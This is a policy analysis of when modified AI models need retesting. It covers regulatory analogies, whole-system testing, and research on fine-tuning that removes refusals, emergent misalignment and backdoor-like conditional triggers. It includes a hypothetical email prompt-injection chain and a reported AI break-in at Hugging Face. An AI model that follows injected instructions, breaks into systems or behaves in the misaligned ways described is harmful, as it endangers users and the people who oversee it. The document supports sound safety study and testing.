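The law also limits drift from the version that the FDA reviewed. Manufacturers bring many devices to market by showing that each is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, they must compare the new device with the version that the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. A modified version can serve as the reference only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

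An AI developer could use a similar plan for its routine updates. The plan would set a minimum refusal rate for dangerous requests and a maximum for the model's scores on cyber and weapons tests. The developer could immediately release any update that stayed within both limits. This would partly answer the complaint that reviews delay repairs, because the plan could cover fixes for safety faults.

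Plans might even cover customers' fine-tunes. The FDA accepts plans for "local adaptations", changes that differ between hospitals or patients, if the manufacturer describes the conditions that call for them. A developer with a fine-tuning service could similarly describe the kinds of training it allows and the tests each customer's version must pass. It could run those tests automatically on its own machines.

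Advance approval would work less well for large changes. A medical device has a stated purpose, and changes made under a plan must stay within that purpose. The FDA believes that most changes to the conditions a device is for, or the patients it serves, would be difficult to assess in advance. A frontier model has no comparable limit, and developers often retrain models to gain abilities whose extent they cannot predict. Approving modest updates in advance would help with larger ones mainly by leaving testers more time for them.

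The FDA's method is also designed for manufacturers that need permission to sell. CAISI cannot penalise a developer for departing from a plan, and someone who fine-tunes downloaded weights has no plan to follow. The aviation rules suit that person better because they place the duty on anyone who makes a major change. A testing law could combine the two, with developers filing plans before they update their own models and independent modifiers applying separately.

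### What repeat testing would cost

The main objection to repeat testing is its cost, both to small modifiers and to CAISI. Supporters can reply that a second test need not be as long as the first. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) explains that its rule is meant to evaluate a proposed change and its effect on the product, without certifying the whole product again. In a 2012 document of the same title, the FAA had already revised the earlier wording, which required applicants to show that the entire "changed product" complied.

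The FAA had a safety reason for this as well as a financial one. It argued in its 2000 rule that requiring unaffected areas of a product to meet newer standards could cause unforeseen problems in development and make the product less safe. The same could happen with an AI model if a developer had to retrain behaviour that already worked well.

For the security company's fine-tune, CAISI might run the full set of cyber tests but only a short check on chemistry and biology, testing those areas further only if the short check found a change. This would save the most work when CAISI already had results for the original model and could run the same questions on both versions. It would save much less if the original developer had never given CAISI access.

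Aviation also shows that the worry about small companies is reasonable. When the FAA proposed its rule in 1997, it certified that the rule would not significantly affect small businesses or other small entities. By 2000 it had concluded that the rule could significantly affect a substantial number of them, and it revised the rule to meet most of their concerns. Today, someone who changes an aeroplane weighing no more than 6,000 pounds can generally use the standards in its original certificate, though the FAA can ask for more if the change is significant.

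An AI law could make a similar allowance for modified versions of weaker models. In the earlier example, no single fine-tune could bring a model that scored below 60 to the dangerous level, so a small developer modifying such a model could skip the cyber test. The allowance would work only if the 10-point limit were right. It would also have to count earlier modifications, or a series of exempt fine-tunes could take a model past 70 without any test.

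Delays also burden developers. De Mooy would set a maximum length for each review and let the developer release the model when time ran out, unless the government could name a legal power to stop it. Developers would receive written reasons for any restriction and could appeal to another authority. These rules would protect against slow or arbitrary reviews, and a small developer modifying a model would need that protection more than OpenAI would. But the rules would not give CAISI more staff, so repeat testing remains manageable only if officials can separate substantial changes from minor ones with little work.

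### Testing the product people use

Retesting the weights would still miss dangers that arise from how a company uses a model. De Mooy argues that risk increasingly depends on which models call which others, what tools and data they can reach, and how permissions and failures spread between them. Existing policies attach duties to individual models. She wants these policies to cover agentic systems too, in which one or more models act through software tools, and to hold whoever assembles and deploys such a system accountable for it.

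Suppose the security company's product contains two models. One reads clients' email and writes summaries, but cannot run commands. The other runs commands on clients' servers and takes its instructions from the summaries. An attacker sends an email with a hidden instruction, the first model copies it into a summary, and the second carries it out. Testers would discover this attack only by testing the two models together, because the first cannot touch a server by itself and the second does its job properly when given ordinary instructions.

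Tools also let a model act on what it knows. In July 2026 an OpenAI system broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share models. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* mentions the incident among recent warnings about AI. A model limited to answering questions in a chat window could have explained how to break in, but a person would have had to do it.

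Testing the whole product would also show whether its safeguards work. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra with the cyber safeguards off, and OpenAI replied that the version on sale had stricter ones. That test could not show whether OpenAI was right, but a second test, of the version on sale, would have. The same kind of test would show whether a host had removed a filter.

Others besides De Mooy also look beyond the model. Burak Oktenli, who defends leaving open-weight models out of the White House framework, wants high-risk systems tested as they run. In medicine, the FDA's 2024 guidance lists an article by Gerke and colleagues (2020) whose title calls for "a system view" of software that uses machine learning. People who disagree about how much to regulate models can therefore agree that testing only the model is not enough. However, De Mooy bases her case on how these systems fit together,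 and she offers no measurements of how often a system proves dangerous when its parts had seemed safe.

Gottheimer addresses part of the problem in a separate bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, which he introduced with Mike Lawler on 9 September. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) claims that most organisations cannot reliably tell how many unauthorised agents are running in their systems, who built them or what they can access. Employees may have started these agents, or they may have arrived inside a supplier's software. If that is right, many working systems have never been examined, and some organisations could not submit theirs for testing because they do not know they have them. The bill aims to help businesses and federal agencies find and stop such agents.

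### Where whole-system testing would stop

Whole-system testing has no obvious limit, and no government body could test every system. A dentist who connects a chatbot to an appointment calendar has assembled a system. A product with ten optional tools has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations of tools before anyone changes the model or its instructions.

Testers can reduce the number of tests by switching on all ten of the product's tools at once. If the product cannot break into a network with all ten, it should not be able to with fewer, so one test can stand in for all 1,024 combinations. This method works for testing capabilities but not safeguards, because one of the ten might be the step that asks a person to approve each command, and a customer who switched it off would have a more dangerous product.

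Another way is to approve a design instead of each installation, as aviation does. The holder of a supplemental type certificate can give other people written permission to use it to alter their own aircraft. Similarly, the maker of an AI agent could have one standard set-up tested. Customers could rely on the result if they installed that set-up unchanged, but not if they gave the agent an administrator's password or connected it to another model.

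A law could also limit testing to systems that combine a highly capable model with dangerous access, such as the power to run commands on other people's computers without human approval. That would cover the security company's product but not the dentist's calendar. The hospital group's model would probably be exempt if it only summarised records, but not if the group later let it change the settings of equipment on its network.

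De Mooy asks for less than universal testing. She accepts that the government's review of frontier models doesn't have to solve the problem of whole systems yet, but thinks it should at least acknowledge the problem. Her emphasis on the company that assembles a system would also allow that company to do most of the testing, while officials check the most dangerous cases.

Even a limited rule would have to account for systems that change faster than models, since a company can connect a new tool in minutes. The medical-device approach could help. The company would list in advance the tools it might add, the access each would have and the tests the system must pass afterwards. A tool not on the list would need a new review.

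## Whether tests of the original model predict what modified versions do

Researchers can find out how much a modification changes a model by measuring the model, fine-tuning it and measuring it again. So far, the results differ for capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. A thorough test of the original gives a reasonable estimate of what a modified version can do, but a poor one of how it will behave or whether it will still refuse dangerous requests. (Compression and serving software can also change a model's behaviour, but the experiments here concern further training.)

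### Estimating the worst case before release

A developer can estimate how dangerous outsiders could make a model by fine-tuning it for dangerous tasks and testing the result before publishing the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls such tests necessary before an open-weight release, because ordinary tests of the released model give only a lower bound on the worst case.

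OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of at least $1 million, who still could not train a comparable model from scratch. They then made three modified versions, none of which OpenAI released:

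- One answered almost every unsafe request and kept its scores on general benchmarks.
- One had further training on biology tasks, with a web browser to look things up.
- One had further training on 264 hacking puzzles, in which a model working at a command line has to find a hidden piece of text.

The researchers compared these versions with the original, with three other open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. They chose o3 because OpenAI had already judged it below "High", the level at which the company considers a model to significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm. In biology, that means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. If the fine-tuned versions did no better than o3, they were probably below High too.

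Fine-tuning made a large difference in biology. On one set of long written questions about biological threats, the original model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human experts' 20 per cent. The fine-tuned version still fell short of experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols. It beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge but did worse on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four outside tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

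The cyber training made hardly any difference. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and every version did worse than o3. No model, including o3, succeeded on any of the five simulated networks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field.

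Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gain to removing refusals and adding a browser. This matters for the one-test argument because a tester who had a version without refusals, such as developers often give CAISI, would have seen most of the gain by connecting it to a browser, without training the model on any biology. Further fine-tuning seems to add little to this model once testers have removed the refusals and supplied the tools.

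Attackers may be able to improve other models more through further training, because OpenAI had already given gpt-oss extensive reinforcement learning, which left less to add than in a less thoroughly trained model. The researchers also list reasons why they may have underestimated the worst case. Their data sets were fairly small, the puzzles included no real undiscovered software flaws, the tools were basic, and they did not restore the dangerous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. OpenAI was also assessing its own product, and the results contributed to its decision to release the model.

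The cyber result is particularly hard to apply to newer models. Most of gpt-oss's failures had little to do with hacking. It managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon, and training on hacking puzzles could do little about that. A model as good at long tasks as GPT-6.2 Astra might gain more from specialist training if specialist knowledge were the main thing it lacked, or less if it already had that knowledge.

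Wallace and colleagues also warn against judging each open-weight release only by what it adds to the models already available, because a series of releases could reach High even if each one added little. They recommend considering a model's absolute capability as well.

Few studies are comparable to OpenAI's. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model known to have had such tests reported before release. The paper adds that the result of even a standard fine-tuning attempt depends on choices such as the training algorithm, the number of steps and the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. Testers may therefore get a disappointing result only because they chose badly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also says it is unclear how to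 estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously. The best evidence for relying on a single test thus comes largely from one company's study of one model, which is now more than a year old.

### Tools, longer reasoning and repeated attempts

A model can become more capable after release because users find better ways to run it. They may connect it to new tools, let it reason longer or have it try again.

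The evidence on how much this adds is mixed. *Open Technical Problems* cites work in which a small amount of fine-tuning and longer reasoning took a model well beyond its advertised capabilities. Wallace and colleagues found much smaller gains. When they asked gpt-oss the same biology question several times and took the most common answer, its scores did not improve. In the cyber tests, they also had the model propose several next steps and pick the best, and separately trained it on successful solutions from another model. Nothing they tried added more than four percentage points. But they were already running gpt-oss at its highest reasoning setting, so its starting scores probably included much of the gain from longer reasoning.

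The value of a tool depends on the task, so a tester cannot measure its benefit in one field and assume the same benefit in another. The browser helped considerably in biology, but in the cyber tests the fine-tuned model made no attempt to use it 74 per cent of the time, and browsing helped it make progress only 4 per cent of the time.

Repeated attempts can matter more. If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent, it will solve the task at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A 5 per cent chance on one attempt becomes 40 per cent over 10 attempts and 92 per cent over 50. Real tasks differ in difficulty, and the model may never solve some of them, so its success rate usually rises more slowly than this formula predicts. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 per cent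 of the professional-level set.

Whether an attacker can make 367 attempts depends on the target. Someone searching published source code for flaws can keep trying unnoticed for as long as the budget allows, while someone attacking a live network risks detection with each attempt. A government test that measures only single attempts would therefore understate the danger to published code more than the danger to live networks, and cheaper computing will widen that gap even if nobody modifies the model.

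### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in areas unrelated to the training data. Jan Betley and colleagues found the best-known example in 2025, and *Nature* published a version of their work in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained insecure code. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about it.

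The fine-tuned model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions answers that told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a quick way to make money, and advocated eradicating humanity. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports two misalignment rates from the original work. About 20 per cent of answers were misaligned on eight questions that the original researchers selected afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour, compared with 6 per cent on 48 questions chosen in advance. The lower figure is a better guide to how often the model misbehaved across a broad range of questions, though even 6 per cent would be alarming in a product with many users.

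In the original experiment's two controls, models fine-tuned on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and models fine-tuned on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes apparently did not either. The second result suggested that the model was learning something from the apparent intention behind the code, since the educational models and the misaligned ones had both been trained to write insecure code.

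The effect also occurs outside programming. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Each set of incorrect advice made the model broadly misaligned, while correct advice on the same subjects did not. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. When the researchers mixed correct and incorrect advice, the outcome depended on the share that was incorrect. A hospital group's model fine-tuned on sound medical answers therefore resembles the models trained on correct advice, but one fine-tuned on records that contain a lot of bad advice may not.

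#### What newer experiments found

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, where deceptive answers rose by 23.1 percentage points. They trained each open-weight model twice, with different random starting conditions. Only two of the 12, both with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned both times. Three others became misaligned in only one run, so a test of one fine-tuned version may not even predict the behaviour of a second version made from the same data.

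Reckless medical advice had a much wider effect, making all 12 models in that experiment more misaligned and seven of them less truthful. Some of the misalignment was to be expected because the researchers' questions about safety and harm overlap with medical advice. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), versions fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers to 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of questions outside those subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an earlier study of open-weight models that found rates well under 1 per cent. These rates are hard to compare because they depend on the training data, the questions and the scoring rules.

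Domingues and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by fine-tuning eight open-weight models on the same 13 data sets and testing them for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out test questions on the subject of the training data. They also measured each change relative to the largest possible increase, using the formula (r′ − r) / (1 − r), where r is the rate of misbehaviour before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate afterwards. A rise from 20 to 60 per cent is therefore a shift of 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5.

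Average shifts ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Most control versions, trained on good answers to the same prompts, hardly changed. The two newest models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, had the smallest average shifts, which may be a sign of progress. However, the fine-tuning method applied to only part of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual internal design, which could explain its result, and Gemma-4-31B still had a shift of 0.425 in deception. The researchers trained each model only once on each data set, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs.

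Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's size and its susceptibility, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible. The two results may be compatible, because the largest model in the first study had 70 billion weights, and in the second the insecure code had a consistent effect only above 200 billion. Frontier models are probably in the size range with the least evidence. The closed models in these experiments were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, all much less capable than the models on sale in late 2026.

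#### Could a test of the original have predicted this?

A good safety score for the original model is weak evidence that modified versions will be safe. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned tended to deteriorate more (a correlation of −0.60), although the researchers caution that this may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning. When Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

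A modified model's behaviour depends on how long it was trained as well as on the data. In five of the seven runs in which insecure code caused misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein could have avoided it by stopping earlier, after the model had learned at least 90 per cent of the task. With the medical data, stopping early in this way never prevented general misalignment. A tester who knows the original model and the training data may therefore also need to know when training stopped to predict how the modified version will behave.

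Testers may eventually be able to predict some effects of fine-tuning from the original model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads a prompt. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) used these activations to predict, to some extent, how well aligned the model's answers to particular questions would be after narrow fine-tuning. If the method becomes reliable, testers could use it to find a model's weak points before anyone modifies it. The results are promising, but so far they come from controlled experiments, and the method requires access to the model's internal workings.

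Even a direct test of the modified version can miss misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 recipes, of which 20 per cent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of answers were misaligned.

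They found the same pattern with insecure code. When 20 per cent of the training examples contained insecure code and the rest were ordinary conversations, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4 per cent on the standard questions. It rose to 22.3 per cent with an instruction to answer in the form of Python code. GPT-4.1's rate rose from below 2.1 per cent to 31.2 per cent under the same conditions.

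This weakens two of the earlier findings. Wang and colleagues had eliminated the misalignment with as few as 200 harmless examples, but Dubiński and colleagues could still bring it out after training on 10,000, with prompts that resembled code. The control with educational requests had not seemed to cause misalignment, but GPT-4.1 became misaligned after that training when the test prompts also mentioned an educational purpose.

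To test a modified version properly, then, an examiner needs to know roughly what the modifier trained it on. For the security company that fine-tunes a model on records of past break-ins, the test should include both the standard questions and ordinary questions set among log files and attack code. CAISI could not design such a test from the original model alone, because the company's data would not yet be involved.

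### Refusals after ordinary fine-tuning

Well-meant fine-tuning can also make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises several studies in which harmless examples from standard training sets weakened refusals. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an estimate by Rim and colleagues that harmless fine-tuning raises the rate of harmful responses by 6.51 per cent in dense models, which use all their weights for every word.

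Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), researchers fine-tuned two open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics word problems. Both models became substantially less safe, though not as unsafe as models trained on harmful examples. A training method designed to protect refusals preserved much more of the refusal behaviour, and the models still learned the mathematics. The models have only 2 and 8 billion weights, so it is uncertain how much safety a frontier model would lose.

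One explanation is that recognising a dangerous request and refusing it are separate steps. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that routes dangerous requests to a refusal. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that fine-tuning suppressed refusals in models that process speech and other sounds, but that these models could still detect harmful requests. If this is right, a modifier may be able to restore refusals fairly easily, because the model can still distinguish dangerous requests from others.

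The usual refusal test measures the share of harmful requests that a model answers unsafely. A well-trained original model scores close to zero, so the test has little value for predicting how modified versions will behave. Suppose two models each answer none of 300 harmful requests, but after the same fine-tuning on mathematics, one answers 6 and the other 90. Someone deciding which model to modify could not have used the original scores to choose between them.

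Closed-weight models have the same weakness if their developers let customers fine-tune them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes an experiment in which fine-tuning compromised the safeguards of both Llama 2, an open-weight model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service. But the developer of a closed model can still keep its filters and monitoring in place.

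People can also remove safeguards deliberately, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers much easier with open-weight models than with closed ones.

### Making a model harder to change

A single test would be more useful if later training could not easily change what the test measured. But further training can remove most of the protections that developers add after the main training. The Singapore Consensus reports that the best methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning.

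A more durable method is to keep the knowledge out of the model from the start. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had removed texts related to biological threats. A program first searched for suspicious terms. In the stricter version, it discarded every text with enough of them, about 8 per cent of the main training data. In the milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged texts during the last stage of training and kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

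The filtered models did as well as the others on general subjects. On questions about biological threats that required them to judge each possible answer separately, they did no better than chance. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as models with the rival protections. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid "circuit breaking", a protection added after the main training that scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects.

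All that further training amounted to less than 0.1 per cent of the 550 billion tokens in the original training, far below the EU's one-third threshold. A developer that wants its safeguards to keep working after modification has to plan for changes that count as minor under the law.

But a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a search tool. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of protections withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied texts. The models were also small by frontier standards, and the tests measured knowledge of biology, which is only part of what an attacker would need.

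How much data a developer removes also seems to matter. OpenAI filtered the gpt-oss training data for dangerous biology and roughly halved several biology data sets. Yet Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, for which those data sets had not been reduced. Developers who report filtering their data may have removed anything from a little of the relevant material to almost all of it, and testers would need to know how much.

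Filtering also does not solve the problem of tendencies. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a study that tried four mixtures of pre-training data and found that the model was still open to emergent misalignment after narrow fine-tuning with every one. Filtering is probably also less useful against hacking than against biological weapons, because a model needs much of the same knowledge to attack software as to write and repair it.

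### What a single test can answer

The table assumes that testers have examined the original without safeguards, given it suitable tools and allowed it many attempts.

| Question about a modified version | Can a test of the original answer it? | What else a tester would need |
|---|---|---|
| What could someone obtain if the refusals were gone? | Largely yes | Updated results as tools improve and computing gets cheaper |
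| How much could specialist fine-tuning add? | Only if testers also fine-tune the original for dangerous tasks | Similar studies on current models, including closed ones |
| Does it misbehave on subjects unrelated to its training? | No | A test of the modified version, with prompts that resemble its training data |
| Does it still refuse dangerous requests? | No | A refusal test of the modified version |

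To find out how well original tests predict real modifications, researchers would need to follow a representative sample of them. Most existing experiments use data chosen to cause trouble, and few customers train a model on poisonous recipes. A developer with a fine-tuning service could run the experiment with CAISI or UK AISI:

1. The testers examine several current models without refusals. They fine-tune each for dangerous tasks and write down the highest scores they expect any modified version to reach.
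2. The developer draws a random sample of its customers' fine-tuned versions, with the customers' consent. The testers add a sample of published fine-tunes of open-weight models.
3. The testers give every version the same capability and refusal tests as its original, along with questions that resemble its training data.
4. They also test each original several times, so that they can distinguish real changes from chance variation.

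The sample would have to be large because dangerous changes may be rare. If none of n randomly chosen versions exceeds the predicted limit, we can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 3/n of all versions do. Even if 300 versions were tested and none exceeded the limit, the rate could still be 1 per cent, or 1,000 dangerous versions among 100,000.

Random sampling would show what ordinary customers do to a model, but would probably miss a skilled attacker. The testers would also need a second group of specialists, who had not seen the predictions, to try to exceed the predicted capabilities on a realistic budget. If the specialists repeatedly failed on models as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, governments would have good reason to rely on the original model's capability results. They would still have to check a modified version's refusals and behaviour separately.

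## Which changes should trigger a new test, and how many tests that would mean

Some modified versions need their own test, because testing the original model reveals little about how a modified version behaves, including what it refuses. No government could test every modified version, so a law has to specify which changes require a new test. It could base this on the compute spent on the change, a measured change in the model's capabilities, a list of specific kinds of change, or the developer's own judgement.

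These options roughly match the four possible elements of a legal definition discussed in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Institute for Law & AI): technical inputs, capability metrics, deployment context, and "epistemic elements", meaning what someone knows or believes about the model.

### Judging a trigger

The institute's researchers have written mainly about defining frontier models, but their criteria also work for defining substantial change. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that a rule should be proportionate and appropriately narrow, and that policies with different aims need different criteria for what they cover. They also expect that lawmakers will have to update numerical thresholds, because these are particularly likely to become obsolete.

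A definition can also stop serving its purpose, which the Institute for Law & AI calls "governance misspecification". This happens when a law uses something easy to check, such as training compute, as a proxy for what lawmakers care about, and the proxy stops being accurate. A trigger for new tests is meant to find changes that make a model more dangerous, so a good one catches most of those changes and few others.

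American agencies may also need explicit permission to decide which changes trigger a new test. Under the major questions doctrine, courts reject an agency's claim to power over matters of great economic or political significance unless Congress has clearly authorised it. The Institute for Law & AI thinks an agency's definition of frontier AI could plausibly raise such a question in some contexts. A bill that relies on the Commerce Department to define "substantial modification" would be legally safer if it expressly gave the department that power.

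### Compute spent on the change

Under a compute trigger, the modifier adds up the operations its training will use and compares the total with a fixed number or, as in the EU's one-third rule, with a share of the original model's training compute. It can do this before training starts, without officials testing anything. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) recommends using compute as a filter that leads to further scrutiny, because a compute threshold spares small companies, universities and individual researchers but does not measure precisely how harmful a model may be.

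The trigger misses changes that need little compute, including the removal of refusals and most specialist fine-tuning. It also catches some changes that use a lot of compute but hardly affect the dangers CAISI tests for, such as a large training run to teach a model thirty more languages. A company can avoid the trigger by splitting its training into stages or by finding a more efficient method. In *The Limits of Thresholds*, the model developer Cohere warns that companies may game compute thresholds instead of dealing with risks. It suggests adjusting the thresholds over time and defining more clearly how to count FLOP.

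Thresholds are easier to update under some laws than others. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the European Commission can amend the AI Act's thresholds itself to reflect more efficient algorithms and hardware, whereas California's SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment.

### A measured change in capability

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, commissioned Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues' *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (2025) to study how to measure whether a modified model has become a new one. The study is one in a series of six outside studies that, according to the European Commission (2025), informed its July 2025 guidelines.

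The baseline is the original model. Testers give both versions the same questions, graded by difficulty, and estimate each version's level in four broad cognitive domains. They then add up the differences:

d = |C₁ − C′₁| + |C₂ − C′₂| + |C₃ − C′₃| + |C₄ − C′₄|

Here C is the original model's level in each domain, and C′ is the modified version's. If d exceeds a cut-off, the modified version counts as a new model.

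Pacchiardi and colleagues don't suggest a cut-off. They regard choosing one as a policy decision, and think it may require data on how many modified models each possible cut-off would catch. Any cut-off would at least have to exceed the random variation between two runs of the same model.

They also describe a finer measure, Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement (CAPA), which compares the two versions' answers question by question. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides the result by one minus the chance agreement. Suppose each version answers 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly, and they choose the same answer 95 per cent of the time. Two unrelated models of that accuracy would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓, or about 65 per cent, of the questions. CAPA is then (0.95 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or 0.86, where 1 means complete agreement.

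Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the four-domain profile because the AI Act is concerned with models that can do many things. They accept that the profile is unsuitable for detecting improvement at a few specific tasks. That makes it a poor fit for CAISI, which looks for a few specific dangers. Suppose the security company's fine-tune becomes much better at breaking into networks, but its level in each broad domain rises by only 0.1. Then d is 0.4. A badly compressed copy that loses 0.5 in every domain has a d of 2. With a cut-off of 1, officials would treat the weakened copy as a new model, but not the fine-tune that had become better at hacking.

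A version for national security testing could measure hacking, chemistry and biology skills separately and count only increases. It would still miss a model that had stopped refusing requests the original refused, unless testers also measured tendencies, which Pacchiardi and colleagues leave to later work. It would also miss added tools, because they treat those as changes to the surrounding system rather than the model. Someone who modified a model could try to defeat the comparison by training it to answer the test questions as the original does, so testers would have to keep the questions secret.

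The larger drawback is that someone has to run the tests to find out whether the model needs testing. To reduce this burden, the study proposes experiments on common methods such as low-rank adaptation. Researchers would vary the amounts of compute and data, measure d each time, and see whether those amounts predict it. The results would have to allow for the modifier's aim, since adding a skill is much harder than removing one. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can limit in advance how much fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, so even changes made under a pre-approved plan would need testing.

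### The kind of change

A law could instead list events that require a test, such as publishing the weights, opening a fine-tuning service, removing a filter, giving a model access to a command line, or training it on material about hacking or weapons. The company would check each planned change against the list. Officials could easily verify many of these events, because a published model or a new service is visible from outside the company.

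The AI Act takes a related approach to high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. It treats a change as substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and the change either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of repurposing an ordinary system for a high-risk area. The Act's definition does not fit frontier models well, because they have no single intended purpose.

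A list misses whatever its drafters did not think of, as well as large gains from ordinary retraining when the product stays the same. It also catches harmless cases, such as a fine-tuning service for a weak model, or training on a few pages of advice about passwords. Companies can avoid it by choosing how they describe a change. The security company might describe its records of break-ins as customer-support data, and officials would have to inspect the data to challenge that description.

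The table applies these three triggers to some typical changes, using a compute threshold of a third of the original model's compute and a list like the one above.

| Change | Compute | Four-domain profile | Listed events |
|---|---|---|---|
| The security company fine-tunes a model for hacking | No test | Probably no test | Test |
| A host removes the cyber filter | No test | No test | Test |
| The developer publishes unchanged weights | No test | No test | Test |
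| The developer retrains heavily, with the same product and customers | Test | Probably a test | No test |
| A company damages a model by compressing it | No test | Possibly a test | No test |

### The developer's own judgement

The remaining option is to let the developer decide, as SB 53 largely does. The developer writes down its criteria, applies them to each change and keeps a record. It knows the change best and can consider factors that no threshold captures.

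A developer also has good reason to call a change minor when a review could delay the release by a month. It may overlook effects it did not test for, and it can avoid the rule by deciding that the rule does not apply. A very cautious developer might instead submit trivial changes so that the government shares the blame if something goes wrong.

Random audits would make this trigger more reliable. If officials checked one in ten of the changes that developers called minor, a developer making 12 such changes a year would have a 72 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹²) of at least one check. Audits would be less useful for the thousands of small modifiers, many of whom lack the staff to assess a model properly.

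It would probably be best to require a short test of dangerous capabilities and refusals after large compute use or a listed event. CAISI would run a full test only if the short test found a material change. Developers would also have to report other changes that they have reason to think are dangerous.

### Distillation and successive small changes

A developer can use distillation to get around a compute trigger without splitting its training runs. Suppose a company trains a model with 30 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens of a frontier model's answers. The usual formula for training compute gives 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹², or 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is less than a 500th of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. A rule about modifications may not apply either, since a distilled model can formally count as new.

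Lawmakers could list distillation from a covered model as a trigger, as the FRONTIER Act does in its emergency provisions. Enforcement would be difficult because a company can collect the model's answers through several accounts without disclosing it. Comparing the new model's answers with those of the suspected source, question by question, might help. Unusually high agreement, especially on wrong answers, would be evidence of distillation, though models trained on similar data may also make similar mistakes.

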